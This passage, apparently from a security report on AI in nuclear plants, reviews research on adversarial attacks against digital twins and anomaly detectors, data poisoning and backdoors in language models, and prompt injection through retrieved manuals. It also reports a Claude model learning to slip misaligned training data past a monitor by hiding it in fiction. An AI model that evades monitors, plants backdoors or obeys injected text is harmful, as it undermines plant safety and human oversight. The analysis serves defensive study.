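The most detailed of these studies concerns digital twins, computer models of equipment that are updated with its live measurements. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) attacked four neural operators, networks that predict what happens throughout a system from the conditions at its boundaries. The system was a heat exchanger of a kind that designers study for advanced reactors. Engineers want to use such networks for live monitoring because a trained one needs only milliseconds, whereas a conventional simulation of the heat exchanger took 45 to 90 minutes.

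Each network received 102 inputs: the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid, and the heat entering through the wall at 100 points. It returned the pressure and three components of velocity at 3,977 points. The researchers trained the networks on 1,236 simulations and kept 310 for testing. In testing, each of the four networks had an average error of 1.3 to 1.5 percent.

The researchers then altered one, three, five or ten inputs in each test case. Every replacement value was within one standard deviation of that input's average in the training data, so no single number looked unusual. A search program looked for the replacements that changed the prediction most. The table shows the share of the 310 cases in which the prediction moved by more than 30 percent. The last column, explained below, shows how widely each network's sensitivity is spread.

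| Network | Error on unaltered data | One input altered | Three inputs altered | Ten inputs altered | Effective number of sensitive inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-DeepONet | 1.45% | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% | 4.4 |
| POD-DeepONet | 1.52% | 24.5% | 25.2% | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| NOMAD | 1.28% | 8.6% | 22.6% | 62.3% | 31.3 |
| MIMONet | 1.34% | 9.4% | 13.1% | 36.1% | 31.9 |

Random replacements within the same limits rarely moved a network's prediction by 30 percent. With three inputs altered, random replacements moved S-DeepONet's prediction that far in 1.0 percent of cases, while chosen replacements did so in 94.5 percent. The highest rate for random replacements, in any network and with any number of altered inputs, was 8.7 percent.

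Roy and colleagues also ran a standard outlier test, which flags a prediction more than three standard deviations from the usual ones. In all four networks, every successful attack that altered a single input passed the test. When the attack altered three inputs, between 0 and 28 percent passed, depending on the network, and none passed for S-DeepONet. The figure of 94.5 percent therefore comes from attacks that a simple check on the output would have caught. The single-input attacks succeeded in 9 to 25 percent of cases, which is still far too many for a system meant to inform decisions about a reactor.

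The 30 percent needs some care as well. The researchers compared each prediction with the same network's prediction for the unaltered inputs. If the fluid really did enter faster, the true pressures and velocities would change, and a perfect simulator fed a false speed would report a changed picture too. The study doesn't separate this correct response from the network's own mistakes. But all four networks learned the same heat exchanger, so physics alone cannot explain why one failed in 94.5 percent of cases and another in 13.1. (The percentages also appear to refer to rescaled outputs, since the highest real pressure in the data is only about 4 percent above the lowest.)

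### Why equally accurate models were not equally robust

To explain the gap, Roy and colleagues measured how concentrated each network's sensitivity is. Let *s*₁ be how far the whole predicted picture moves when the first input changes slightly, *s*₂ the same for the second input, and so on. The effective perturbation dimension is

*d* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … )² / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … )

The value of *d* ranges from 1, when only one input has any effect, to 102, when all 102 have the same effect. With three inputs whose sensitivities are 4, 1 and 1, *d* is 36 / 18 = 2, so the model behaves roughly as if only two inputs mattered. A low value helps an attacker who can reach only a few sensors, provided they are the ones that most affect the model.

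POD-DeepONet's sensitivity is weak, although practically all of it is in a single direction, which by this measure alone should have made the network the easiest to attack. The network also builds every predicted field out of 32 fixed patterns, which limits how wrong the result can get. Its worst error was 37 percent, compared with 63 percent for S-DeepONet, and altering more inputs hardly helped the attacker. MIMONet and NOMAD react strongly to individual inputs, but the effect is spread over about a third of them, so attacks became more successful as the attacker altered more inputs. S-DeepONet's sensitivity is concentrated in a few inputs and is strong enough for an attack to do damage. This explanation fits the results, but it was developed after the attacks and is based on four networks, so it may not hold for other models.

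The accuracy test revealed none of these differences, probably because of how the researchers made the data. In every simulation, the heat entering along the wall follows half a sine wave whose height is set by a single number, so the 100 heat values always rise and fall together. The test therefore shows how well a network handles taller and flatter waves, but not how it responds when one value changes and the other 99 stay the same. Training never pushed the networks to agree on that response either.

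The same feature of the data weakens the claim that the attacks are hard to see. Roy and colleagues argue that the altered inputs would pass common checks on incoming data because each value is within its normal range, but their calculation treats the inputs as independent. Anyone who plotted all 100 heat values would easily spot one that was off the sine curve, even if it was within its normal range. The argument is stronger for inputs that do vary independently.

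All the data in this study came from simulations of one piece of equipment, and the networks were research models that no plant relies on. The attacker could already alter readings before they reached the network and query it freely, but gaining that access takes most of the effort in a real attack on a protected system. The networks also predicted no temperatures, so the paper's warning about a twin that shows safe temperatures while a reactor overheats is an extrapolation. Single-input attacks on S-DeepONet worked on the other three networks only 2 to 6 percent of the time, which is mildly encouraging because an operator who ran two differently built networks would have a fair chance of seeing them disagree.

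### Models that look for forged data

A model can also monitor plant readings for signs of manipulation. In *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure*, Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025) compared four detection methods using data from the Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop (METL) at Argonne National Laboratory. METL pumps molten sodium at up to about 650 °C through vessels and purification equipment resembling parts of a sodium-cooled reactor, but it has no nuclear core.

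The researchers altered copies of 30 days of records from 214 sensors and control settings, leaving the facility itself alone. They wrote 15 attack scenarios. Some shifted temperature readings or replayed old flow data, and others delayed signals or faked valve movements. They ran each scenario at five strengths, from 1 to 100 percent of a preset maximum, and tested four detection methods on every combination, for a total of 300 experiments.

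They scored each method by its AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of attacks a detector catches against the share of normal data it wrongly flags, as the alarm threshold changes. The AUC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen stretch of attacked data a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen stretch of normal data. For example, if three attacked stretches score 9, 6 and 3 and three normal ones score 5, 2 and 1, the attacked stretch scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Random guessing would give 0.5.

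Change-point detection, which looks for abrupt shifts in a signal's statistics, did best, with a mean AUC of 0.785. A recurrent network that learns how each signal develops over time scored 0.636, and a method that checks whether pairs of sensors still move together scored 0.621. The autoencoder scored lowest, at 0.580. It compresses all the readings into a few numbers, tries to rebuild the readings from those numbers, and flags any it rebuilds badly as suspicious.

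Even the best of these is some way from a usable alarm. Its AUC of 0.785 is not a detection rate, and it doesn't show how many false alarms operators would face. The study used readings taken every 30 seconds, so a detector that checked each one and wrongly flagged 1 percent would raise about 29 false alarms a day.

Blakely and colleagues fixed the changes to the data in advance and scaled them up or down, without looking for values that a particular detector would miss. The scores therefore apply to an attacker who doesn't know or care that a detector is there. Under these conditions, the hardest scenario to detect was one that slowly made readings less precise and noisier, much as an ageing sensor would (a score of 0.592).

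Some of the results are odd. The paper calls coordinated attacks across several sites the easiest to detect, at 0.739, yet reports higher scores for attacks that broke physical relationships between sensors (0.903) and for temperature spikes (0.812). Stronger attacks were often no easier to detect, and in two scenarios they tended to be harder. A longer report by the same team, *A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives the same four averages but attributes them to 243 experiments on 12 scenarios. Another 57 experiments would almost certainly have changed at least one average. The averages are best treated as a rough guide.

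Two studies at Purdue University's small research reactor, PUR-1, had better results. In *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework*, Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025) spliced false readings into real records so that the reactor seemed to shut down while it was running at high power. Their network, trained only on normal operation, predicted the neutron count five seconds ahead, and the detector raised an alarm when the readings kept departing from the prediction. It flagged about 81 percent of the falsified seconds and wrongly flagged fewer than 1 percent of normal ones, or about 45 seconds in a typical run of about an hour and a half. Most misses came at the start of an attack, before the false readings had moved away from the true ones.

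In *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*, Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025) replayed a 20-second recording of steady power five times in a row while a reactor shut down. With up to six of nine signals replayed, their autoencoder system identified how many were false, and for how long, with at least 95 percent accuracy.

These falsifications were large and came at dramatic moments, and in both studies the attacker left three signals unaltered, which contradicted the false ones. At METL, replayed data were harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.643, probably because an old recording of a steadily running loop looks much like current data. Dahm and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the detector.

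They argue that forged readings that get past a detector do little harm because they must be very close to the true ones. That would hold if a forgery's size determined both how easily it is detected and how much harm it does, but it need not determine both. In the speed example at the start of this section, changing the reading from 80 percent to 74 removed the alarm completely, while a change of the same size in the other direction would have made the alarm more certain.

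### When the forger plans around the detector

Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, measured how much this matters using records from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels. Four models assessed the condition of the rig's cooler, valve, pump and accumulator, while a detector checked whether the channels were consistent with each other. The detector was decent by the usual standards, catching 82.8 percent of random changes to a single channel with a false alarm rate of about 3 percent.

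The researchers then calculated whether someone who controlled a group of one to four channels could change one of the four judgements without changing, to a first approximation, what the detector measured. This was possible for 64.7 percent of the combinations of group and judgement. The manipulation applies the *Hc* trick from the power grid to models that learned their relationships from data.

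The blind spots arose because this detector compressed 85 quantities into eight values before checking for anomalies. Versions that kept four or fewer values were blind in at least 98.9 percent of combinations, because the attacker could usually adjust more values than the detector checked. A version that kept all 85 quantities had no complete blind spot.

A blind spot found by calculation doesn't guarantee a successful attack, because the calculation is exact only for very small changes. When the researchers ran attacks through one or two channels, those designed around both the detector and the judgement still set off the alarm about half the time, compared with 96 percent for random changes. In a separate trial, a search found an attack that made a faulty component look healthier without setting off the alarm in 94 of 680 cases. The attackers had full knowledge of the models, and the system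 was a hydraulic rig rather than a reactor, so the numbers won't carry over directly. But the results do show that testing with random or preset changes can make a detector look more effective than it is.

The protection also depends on which judgement the attacker wants to change, and a single score for a detector doesn't show this difference. For one pair of channels, Chebolu and colleagues compared how much evidence an attack would leave in the detector for the same amount of harm. The figure for the cooler was more than 400 times that for the accumulator, although the channels and the detector were the same.

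Earlier work on other industrial systems found similar results. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, cut a detector's recall, the share of attacks it caught, from 68 to 12 percent by altering readings from 4 of the 82 sensors in a water distribution system. Simply replaying earlier readings raised more alarms unless the attacker controlled about 95 percent of the readings, which agrees with the results at Purdue. An attacker who had only observed the plant's data, without knowing how the detector worked, could train a separate neural network to make suspicious readings look normal. The altered readings fooled three types of detector.

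In another early experiment, summarised in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), Zizzo and colleagues hid real attacks on a water treatment system by altering, on average, fewer than 3 of 12 sensors. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems*, Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2020) attacked two classifiers trained on labelled examples to recognise attacks on a small power system. The classifiers' performance dropped by 16 and 20 percentage points, and recovered somewhat after the researchers added examples of the attacks on the classifiers to the training data.

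According to *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026), a flexible autoencoder may learn to rebuild subtly forged readings nearly as well as true ones, leaving little error to trigger the alarm. That may partly explain why the autoencoder came last at METL. The attacks in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* change only the arrival times of network messages, not the values in them, so a check on the values finds nothing wrong.

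### Cameras and intrusion sensors

Nuclear sites also monitor their fences, and a model may classify a shape on camera as a person or a deer. An intruder can change what the camera sees by changing clothes or carrying something, without reaching the plant's network, and so already has the access that Roy and colleagues had to assume. Practising is harder, because every attempt at the real fence risks alerting the guards.

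The evidence comes mainly from self-driving cars. Chebolu and colleagues cite work by Cao and others, who built objects that neither a camera nor a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, could detect. Adding a second kind of sensor therefore doesn't guarantee detection if one object can fool both. But a car has to react to its models' output within a second or so, while a guard who doubts an alarm, or the lack of one, can look at the picture or send someone to the fence.

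## What can go wrong before a model reaches the plant?

In the experiments described so far, the attacker altered the readings fed to a finished model, but an attacker can also interfere earlier. Engineers build the pump model from years of maintenance records, and perhaps from a network that another company trained. They then adjust it to the plant's own pumps, install it, and probably retrain it every year or so as the pumps age. Someone who interferes with any of these steps may never need access to the plant's live readings.

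Tampering with a model before it reaches the plant may leave a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. An attacker can plant a backdoor by corrupting the training data, which is called data poisoning. An attacker who runs the training or handles the parameter file can also plant one in other ways.

### What nuclear buyers already check

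Nuclear plants have long had trouble with parts that do not match their paperwork. *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain* (Case Lackner and Zarka, 2025) cites a 1990 report by US government auditors, who found or suspected counterfeit or substandard parts at over 60 percent of operating American plants. People who supply such parts usually do it for money, but a saboteur could use the same route to supply a part designed to fail or to give access to the plant's computers. In 2024, Israeli agents reportedly hid explosives in pagers and walkie-talkies, put a legitimate company's logo on them and sold them to Hezbollah. The explosions killed more than 30 people.

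A buyer can compare a bolt with the steel grade on its certificate, and cut up a sample if the certificate looks doubtful. With software, the buyer can confirm the supplier, version and digital signature. These checks all compare an item with a description of what it should be. A model's learned behaviour has no such description, so they can confirm that the plant received the file the supplier sent, but not that the supplier trained the model on data that no one had tampered with.

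Case Lackner and Zarka point out that ordinary software is not fully transparent either. A buyer could in theory trace every step of a conventional program, but often lacks the information to do so and relies on thorough testing instead. Nuclear buyers are therefore used to accepting products they cannot inspect completely. With a model, however, the supplier may also be unable to answer the buyer's questions, because it built the product on someone else's model and knows little about that model's training data.

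### Collecting the records

El-Khatib and Madani see the logs of networked sensors and vendor-supplied maintenance data as likely places for data poisoning at a nuclear plant. A model trained on corrupted records might learn to treat the early signs of a fault as harmless. Unlike a forged live reading, which affects one decision, a poisoned model keeps making the same mistake after the attacker has left.

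A toy detector shows how little this requires. It raises an alarm when a reading is more than three standard deviations above the average of its past records. The clean records have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 2, so the limit is 106. Suppose someone replaces 5 percent of them with readings of 110:

average = 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 110 = 100.5

variance = 0.95 × 2² + 0.95 × 0.05 × 10² = 8.55

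limit = 100.5 + 3 × √8.55 ≈ 109.3

Most of the increase comes from the wider spread of the records. The average moved by only 0.5, while three standard deviations grew from 6 to 8.8. A reading of 108 would have set off the original alarm but now passes, although nobody has changed the code and the program still calculates what its engineers intended.

The attack has limits, because a reading of 110 still sets off the alarm and anyone who plotted the records would notice a separate cluster there. But a conventional check would probably miss the attack, since the archive has the right number of records, in the right format, from the right sensor. If the false values entered at the sensor, the stored file also matches what the sensor sent.

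Attackers can reach these records through the routes that plants already guard: networks, portable media, insiders and suppliers. A training archive may be easier to reach than the live system because it stays in storage for years and engineers copy it to office machines and share it with contractors.

A plant may have decades of records from normal operation but very few from breakdowns, partly because its staff replace worn parts before they fail. Suppose the pump archive contains 20,000 records of healthy pumps and 20 of failures. Someone who relabels five of the failures as healthy changes 0.025 percent of the archive but removes a quarter of its examples of failure. A check for unusual numbers of edits would be unlikely to flag five.

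To get more examples, a developer can pool records from several plants or buy them from the pump's manufacturer. Each record then has less influence on the model, but the plant can't see how the other organisations handle their data. They may also label failures differently. One plant may record a failure when a pump stops, and another when a technician decides to replace it, so pooled data that nobody has tampered with can still contain errors that look much like poisoning.

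**Simulated data.** A developer can also generate examples with a simulator, as Roy and colleagues did for their four heat exchanger networks. Someone who changes one physical constant in the simulator's settings then corrupts every example. Because all the examples contain the same error, none of them stands out, and testing the model on further simulations won't reveal it. Nuclear engineers already review such settings when a safety analysis depends on them, but they may not think to do so when the simulator's output is training data for a maintenance tool. Checking the simulator's version number would not detect the change. Comparing the examples with measurements from real equipment could reveal the error, but the developer used simulation because such measurements were scarce.

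### The base model

Few plants will train a large model from scratch. A developer usually starts with a base model, which another company has pretrained on a very large, general dataset, and then fine-tunes it, training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular job. Case Lackner and Zarka expect even systems that a plant develops in-house to be built on existing commercial models. Some base models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and adjust their parameters. A plant using one controls the copy it runs but has little information about how the model was made, since the publisher may not release the training data.

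There are also few suppliers to choose from. By the end of 2024, Nvidia had between 70 and 90 percent of the market for AI chips, and a buyer who changes suppliers may still depend on the same companies further down the chain. The same could happen with base models. If two vendors sell a plant different document assistants built on the same open-weight model, a backdoor in that model may be in both, and comparing their answers would not reveal it.

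In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a network to recognise American road signs correctly, except that it classified a stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit sign. When they retrained the network for a different set of signs, the backdoor survived and lowered accuracy by about 25 percent on average when the trigger was present. A company that adapts a base model to its own task can therefore inherit a backdoor without knowing it. Eggers and Sample describe a nuclear equivalent, a face recognition system at a gate that works normally but mistakes an intruder with a small sticker on the face for an employee.

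Until recently, many researchers assumed that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of its training data, which for a large language model would mean an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase into the ordinary training text.

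The attack failed with 100 such documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text, about a twentieth of their share for the smallest model. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, and increasing the other training data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

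In the toy detector, by contrast, clean records dilute forged ones because the limit depends on an average. With 250 forged records, the limit rises to 109.3 in an archive of 5,000 but stays at 106.004 in an archive of 5 million. A large network, however, can apparently learn a separate response to a rare phrase without changing its other answers. So more clean data may well protect the small pump model, but it may not protect the document assistant's base model, whose training text comes largely from the public web.

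These results don't show that someone could reliably control a finished commercial model in this way. Producing gibberish is a simple, obvious behaviour, and a subtler backdoor might need more examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a base model into a useful assistant. Even so, a conventional inventory of components would list the base model's name and version, and nobody could use those to find 250 poisoned documents among billions of words.

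### Fine-tuning and screening

When the plant or its vendor fine-tunes the model, the data set is small enough for people and programs to inspect. A cautious engineer might examine a batch of vendor records separately, or even train a test model on it, before mixing it with the plant's own data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a case where this precaution fails.

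Researchers further trained a small network that could already read handwritten digits, using 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When the researchers then put the patch on new images of those four digits, the network mistook 9.8 percent of them for 7s. The rate rose to 60.5 percent when they repeated the training with 9,000 additional images of 0 to 4 that had correct labels and no patch. Without the patch, the rate was at most 0.3 percent.

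The clean images strengthened the backdoor by making the network rely more on the patch. In the first training set, every image of a 0 to 4 was labelled 7, so the network could associate that label with the digits' shapes and largely ignore the patch. Once the set also included correctly labelled 0s to 4s, only the patch distinguished the ones labelled 7. Extra images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 did not provide this contrast, and adding 9,000 of them instead lowered the rate to 6.2 percent.

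The effect was also strong in a language model. Clarke and colleagues told one copy of a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and nobody reading them could have found a suspicious word. A second copy trained on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that a copy without the German instruction had written for other users, the trained model answered in German to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

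To explain the pattern, Clarke and colleagues use a simple formula for the share *L* of the hidden behaviour that reaches the new model:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples, *n*꜀ is the number of clean ones, and *q* is how closely the clean ones resemble the poisoned ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent the model's tendency to stay as it was. They act like imaginary examples without the hidden behaviour, *a* with only the task and *c* with only the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples transfer 3 percent of the behaviour on their own and 76 percent with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. With only 100 poisoned examples, *L* can't exceed 6 percent however much clean data there is. The formula fits the general shape of the results, but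 doesn't explain why a very large number of poisoned examples sometimes worked with no clean data at all.

Clean data sometimes works against the attacker. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which making a quarter of the data clean almost eliminated a hidden preference. Their own experiments used small models and poison they had designed, and no one appears to have tried the same thing with pump records. Still, their result means that finding a vendor's batch harmless by itself does not show that the final mixture is harmless, so the plant would have to test the model it trains on the combined data.

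Screening each example for suspicious content can also fail, because an attacker who can practise against the screen may learn to get past it. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this at the AI company Anthropic in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They instructed one of the company's Claude models to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would behave against its developers' intentions. The data had to pass a monitor similar to those the company uses to screen real training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role play.

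Anthropic uses such monitors as one of several defences and never deployed the models from this experiment. A dishonest data supplier would also find this harder without a copy of the monitor to practise on. The method has no obvious equivalent for vibration readings, but a document assistant may learn from training exercises, incident scenarios and other fictional accounts that a nuclear plant has good reason to keep.

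### The delivered model

The plant will want to test the finished model before relying on it. Tests on typical inputs can reveal a model that performs poorly overall, including one damaged by crude poisoning. But a backdoored model may do as well on these tests as a clean one, because its answers can all be correct when the input lacks the backdoor's trigger.

Suppose the trigger is one particular combination of 30 yes-or-no features, such as whether each of 30 signals is above its average. There are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible combinations. If a tester chooses inputs at random, a million tests have only about a 0.1 percent chance of including the right one, and a 50 percent chance would take about 744 million tests. Real plant signals are not independent, so some combinations occur much more often than others. This favours the attacker, who can choose a combination that never occurs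 in normal operation, so that tests on real operating records cannot find it.

If testing can't find the backdoor, an expert might hope to find it by studying the parameters. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that there are limits to both approaches. Their first theorem concerns black-box testers, who see only a model's inputs and outputs. Let *h* be an honestly trained classifier and *h*′ the same classifier with a backdoor. For every efficient test *D*,

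| Pr[*D* accepts *h*] − Pr[*D* accepts *h*′] | ≤ negl(*λ*)

where *λ* is the length of the attacker's secret key and negl(*λ*) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one divided by any power of *λ*. In other words, for a long enough key, no test that finishes in a practical time does noticeably better than guessing which classifier it has been given.

The construction uses a digital signature, the technique computers use to check who issued a piece of software. Only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature. The backdoored model gives the normal answer to every input that does not contain one, so a tester would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. The theorem applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, and practically all modern cryptography depends on them.

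An inspector who can read the parameters can easily find the part of the model that checks the signature, according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026). Goldwasser and colleagues have a second, narrower result for this situation. If the trainer uses the prescribed training data and algorithm but cheats when drawing the random numbers the algorithm needs, the resulting backdoor is undetectable to any efficient inspector, even one who has all the parameters and training data.

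This second result requires a network with a single hidden layer whose weights the trainer draws at random from a known distribution. It also assumes, without proof, that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. For networks built on random Fourier features, which turn the inputs into randomly chosen waves, *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) identifies the problem as continuous learning with errors, which roughly means finding a secret direction in noisy data. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) identifies sparse principal component analysis, which means finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

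Goldwasser and colleagues' conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard cryptographic assumptions is too broad for a buyer who can inspect a pretrained network's parameters. Their proof for that case doesn't cover such a network, because it usually has many layers and, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* notes, nobody knows the distribution of its weights. The lack of a proof doesn't mean that its backdoors can be detected. Later constructions extend to arbitrary networks, but they use a form of encryption for programs that is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) addresses deep networks without assuming that the inspector has limited computing power. The theory seems to be getting closer to covering the models that people actually buy.

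### Finding a backdoor

An attacker who can only contribute data is weaker than one who runs the training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Such a backdoor works only if ordinary training can learn the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for that defender to learn.

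Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was simple, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together as the number of examples grew. When the key was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance. This is consistent with the work of Goldwasser and colleagues, because their attacker controls the random numbers or the parameters directly. The argument also excludes an attacker who designs the poisoned inputs around the secret instead of only labelling them.

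It matters to a plant whether a possible attacker supplied some records or trained the model, because a vendor that only contributes maintenance data is less able to hide a backdoor than a company that delivers finished parameters. But Kaneko's theorem assumes that the defender already has many correctly labelled inputs that trigger the backdoor. In practice, these come from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour or from investigations after an incident. A buyer who has never seen the trigger would still have to find it.

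In trigger inversion, a program searches for an input pattern that reliably produces a suspicious output, usually with the same gradients used in training and evasion attacks. Kaneko found that, for one family of trigger rules, an existing trigger inversion method produced labels good enough to reconstruct moderately complex rules, but more complex rules needed more and more examples. The search is therefore more likely to find a simple trigger, such as a sticker or a fixed word, than an unusual combination of 30 plant signals.

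An auditor can also examine how a finished model behaves across many situations. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's version of this audit on three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company and two harmless models. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three sabotaging models and flagged neither of the harmless ones. This is good evidence that such an audit can catch open sabotage. It is weaker evidence that an audit can catch a backdoor, which is concealed, because the researchers had not trained the models to conceal their sabotage.

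### Retraining in service

Eggers and Sample distinguish between fixed training sets and those that keep changing, which have different vulnerabilities. Engineers who train a detector once on a fixed set can take as long as they need to examine it, but if they retrain the detector regularly on recent plant data, anyone who can influence those data gets a new opportunity to corrupt its training each time.

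Suppose the engineers retrain the toy detector every year on the past year's readings and leave out any reading that set off the alarm. Forged readings of 110 would now achieve nothing, because the original limit of 106 excludes them. Readings just under 106 would stay in, however. If they make up 5 percent of the records and the genuine readings are the same as before, the new limit is about 107.3. Forged readings just under that value raise it to 107.9 the next year. If *p* is the forged share, the limit approaches

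100 + 6 / √(1 − 10*p*)

which is 108.5 for a share of 5 percent. At 10 percent the formula gives no finite answer, and the limit never settles. It is 108.4 after the first retraining, 110.3 after the second and 111.9 after the third. The rule that protects the detector against one large forgery does not protect it against a series of small ones. Ordinary wear can have the same effect without any attacker, if each year's slightly rougher readings become part of the next year's idea of normal.

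Purchasing checks are unlikely to catch a problem introduced when a plant retrains a model, because the plant hasn't purchased anything. The code and supplier are the same, and the plant's own staff produced the new parameters with an approved procedure. Unless the plant treats each retrained model as a new delivery, its initial review applies to a model it no longer uses.

Reactors' long service lives make the problem harder. American reactors receive initial licences for 40 years, which many operators extend by 20 years or more. A model retrained every year for that long will go through dozens of training sets. By then, its vendor may have closed, the publisher of its base model may have stopped supporting it, and the engineer who knew why certain records were missing may have retired. A poisoned record can also stay in the archive and be used to train a different model 20 years later.

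A plant can reduce this risk by keeping a protected set of records from when it first tested the equipment and comparing every retrained model with the original on those records. In the toy example, the engineers would see that a reading of 107 no longer raised the alarm. They would still have to decide whether that was wrong, because the old records may no longer describe a healthy pump after an overhaul or a change of bearings.

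## What changes when the component is a language model or an agent?

The pump model and the anomaly detector work on numbers, so an attacker has to change numbers, either in live readings or in an archive. The document assistant works on text, which can contain instructions, so an attacker may only need to plant a sentence in a document that the assistant will later process. The harm depends on whether the assistant only answers questions or can also act.

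### From question to answer

Before anyone asks the assistant a question, a program cuts the plant's manuals, procedures and records into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. A second model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. Real lists have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough for an example. Suppose an engineer asks how to grease the bearing of a pump motor, and the question becomes (0.9, 0.2). A passage on lubrication has the list (0.8, 0.1), and one on the holiday rota has (0.1, 0.7). The search program multiplies the matching entries and adds the results:

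lubrication: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

holiday rota: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.23

The program therefore picks the lubrication passage. The score measures only how closely a passage resembles the question, so a contractor's unchecked note can outrank the plant's approved procedure.

The system then joins the developer's standing instructions, the retrieved passages and the engineer's question into a single text, called the prompt. The prompt enters the model as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model calculates

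*P*(next token | *t*₁, *t*₂, … , *t*ₙ)

This is the probability of each possible next token, given all *n* tokens so far. Repeating this calculation produces the answer.

The tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ include both the developer's instructions and the supplier's manual, and the formula does not distinguish between them. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give the developer's instructions priority. But the model learned that priority from examples, and it can fail like any other learned behaviour.

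A language model can be attacked through prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the model processes and the model follows it as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need an account on the assistant or to know exactly who uses it. Writing something that the assistant's search program will later retrieve can be enough.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Web programmers have dealt with a similar problem for nearly 30 years. Many websites store records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program builds each command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor types into a form. If the form asks for a pump's name, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead, and the database runs it, perhaps revealing every record it holds.

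The solution is a parameterised query. The programmer gives the database a command with a blank in it, and the database fixes the command's structure before it handles the visitor's text, so the text can only fill the blank. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL, the database searches for a pump with that name.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C, who directs platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns security specialists not to expect a fix like the one for SQL injection. David C points out that a database handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the separation, whereas inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Filters, special training and markers around the data are all attempts to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that prompt injection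 will never be completely prevented.

The argument applies to the inside of the model, so developers can still separate commands from data elsewhere in the system, for example by having ordinary code decide which tools may run before the model sees any untrusted text. This protects the model's actions better than its answers, because an assistant that summarises a manual has to let the manual influence the summary, and improper influence reaches the model the same way as proper influence.

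### A sentence in a supplier's manual

Suppose a supplier sends a new manual for a plant's pump motors. The chapter on greasing a bearing has seven steps and a caution to clean out the old grease first, because the new type does not mix with it. Someone at the supplier has added a sentence to the chapter's introduction saying that summaries should list only the steps. When an engineer asks the assistant for a summary, the search program retrieves the chapter and the model follows the added sentence, listing the seven steps correctly but omitting the caution. A technician pumps the new grease in on top of the old, and the bearing wears out early.

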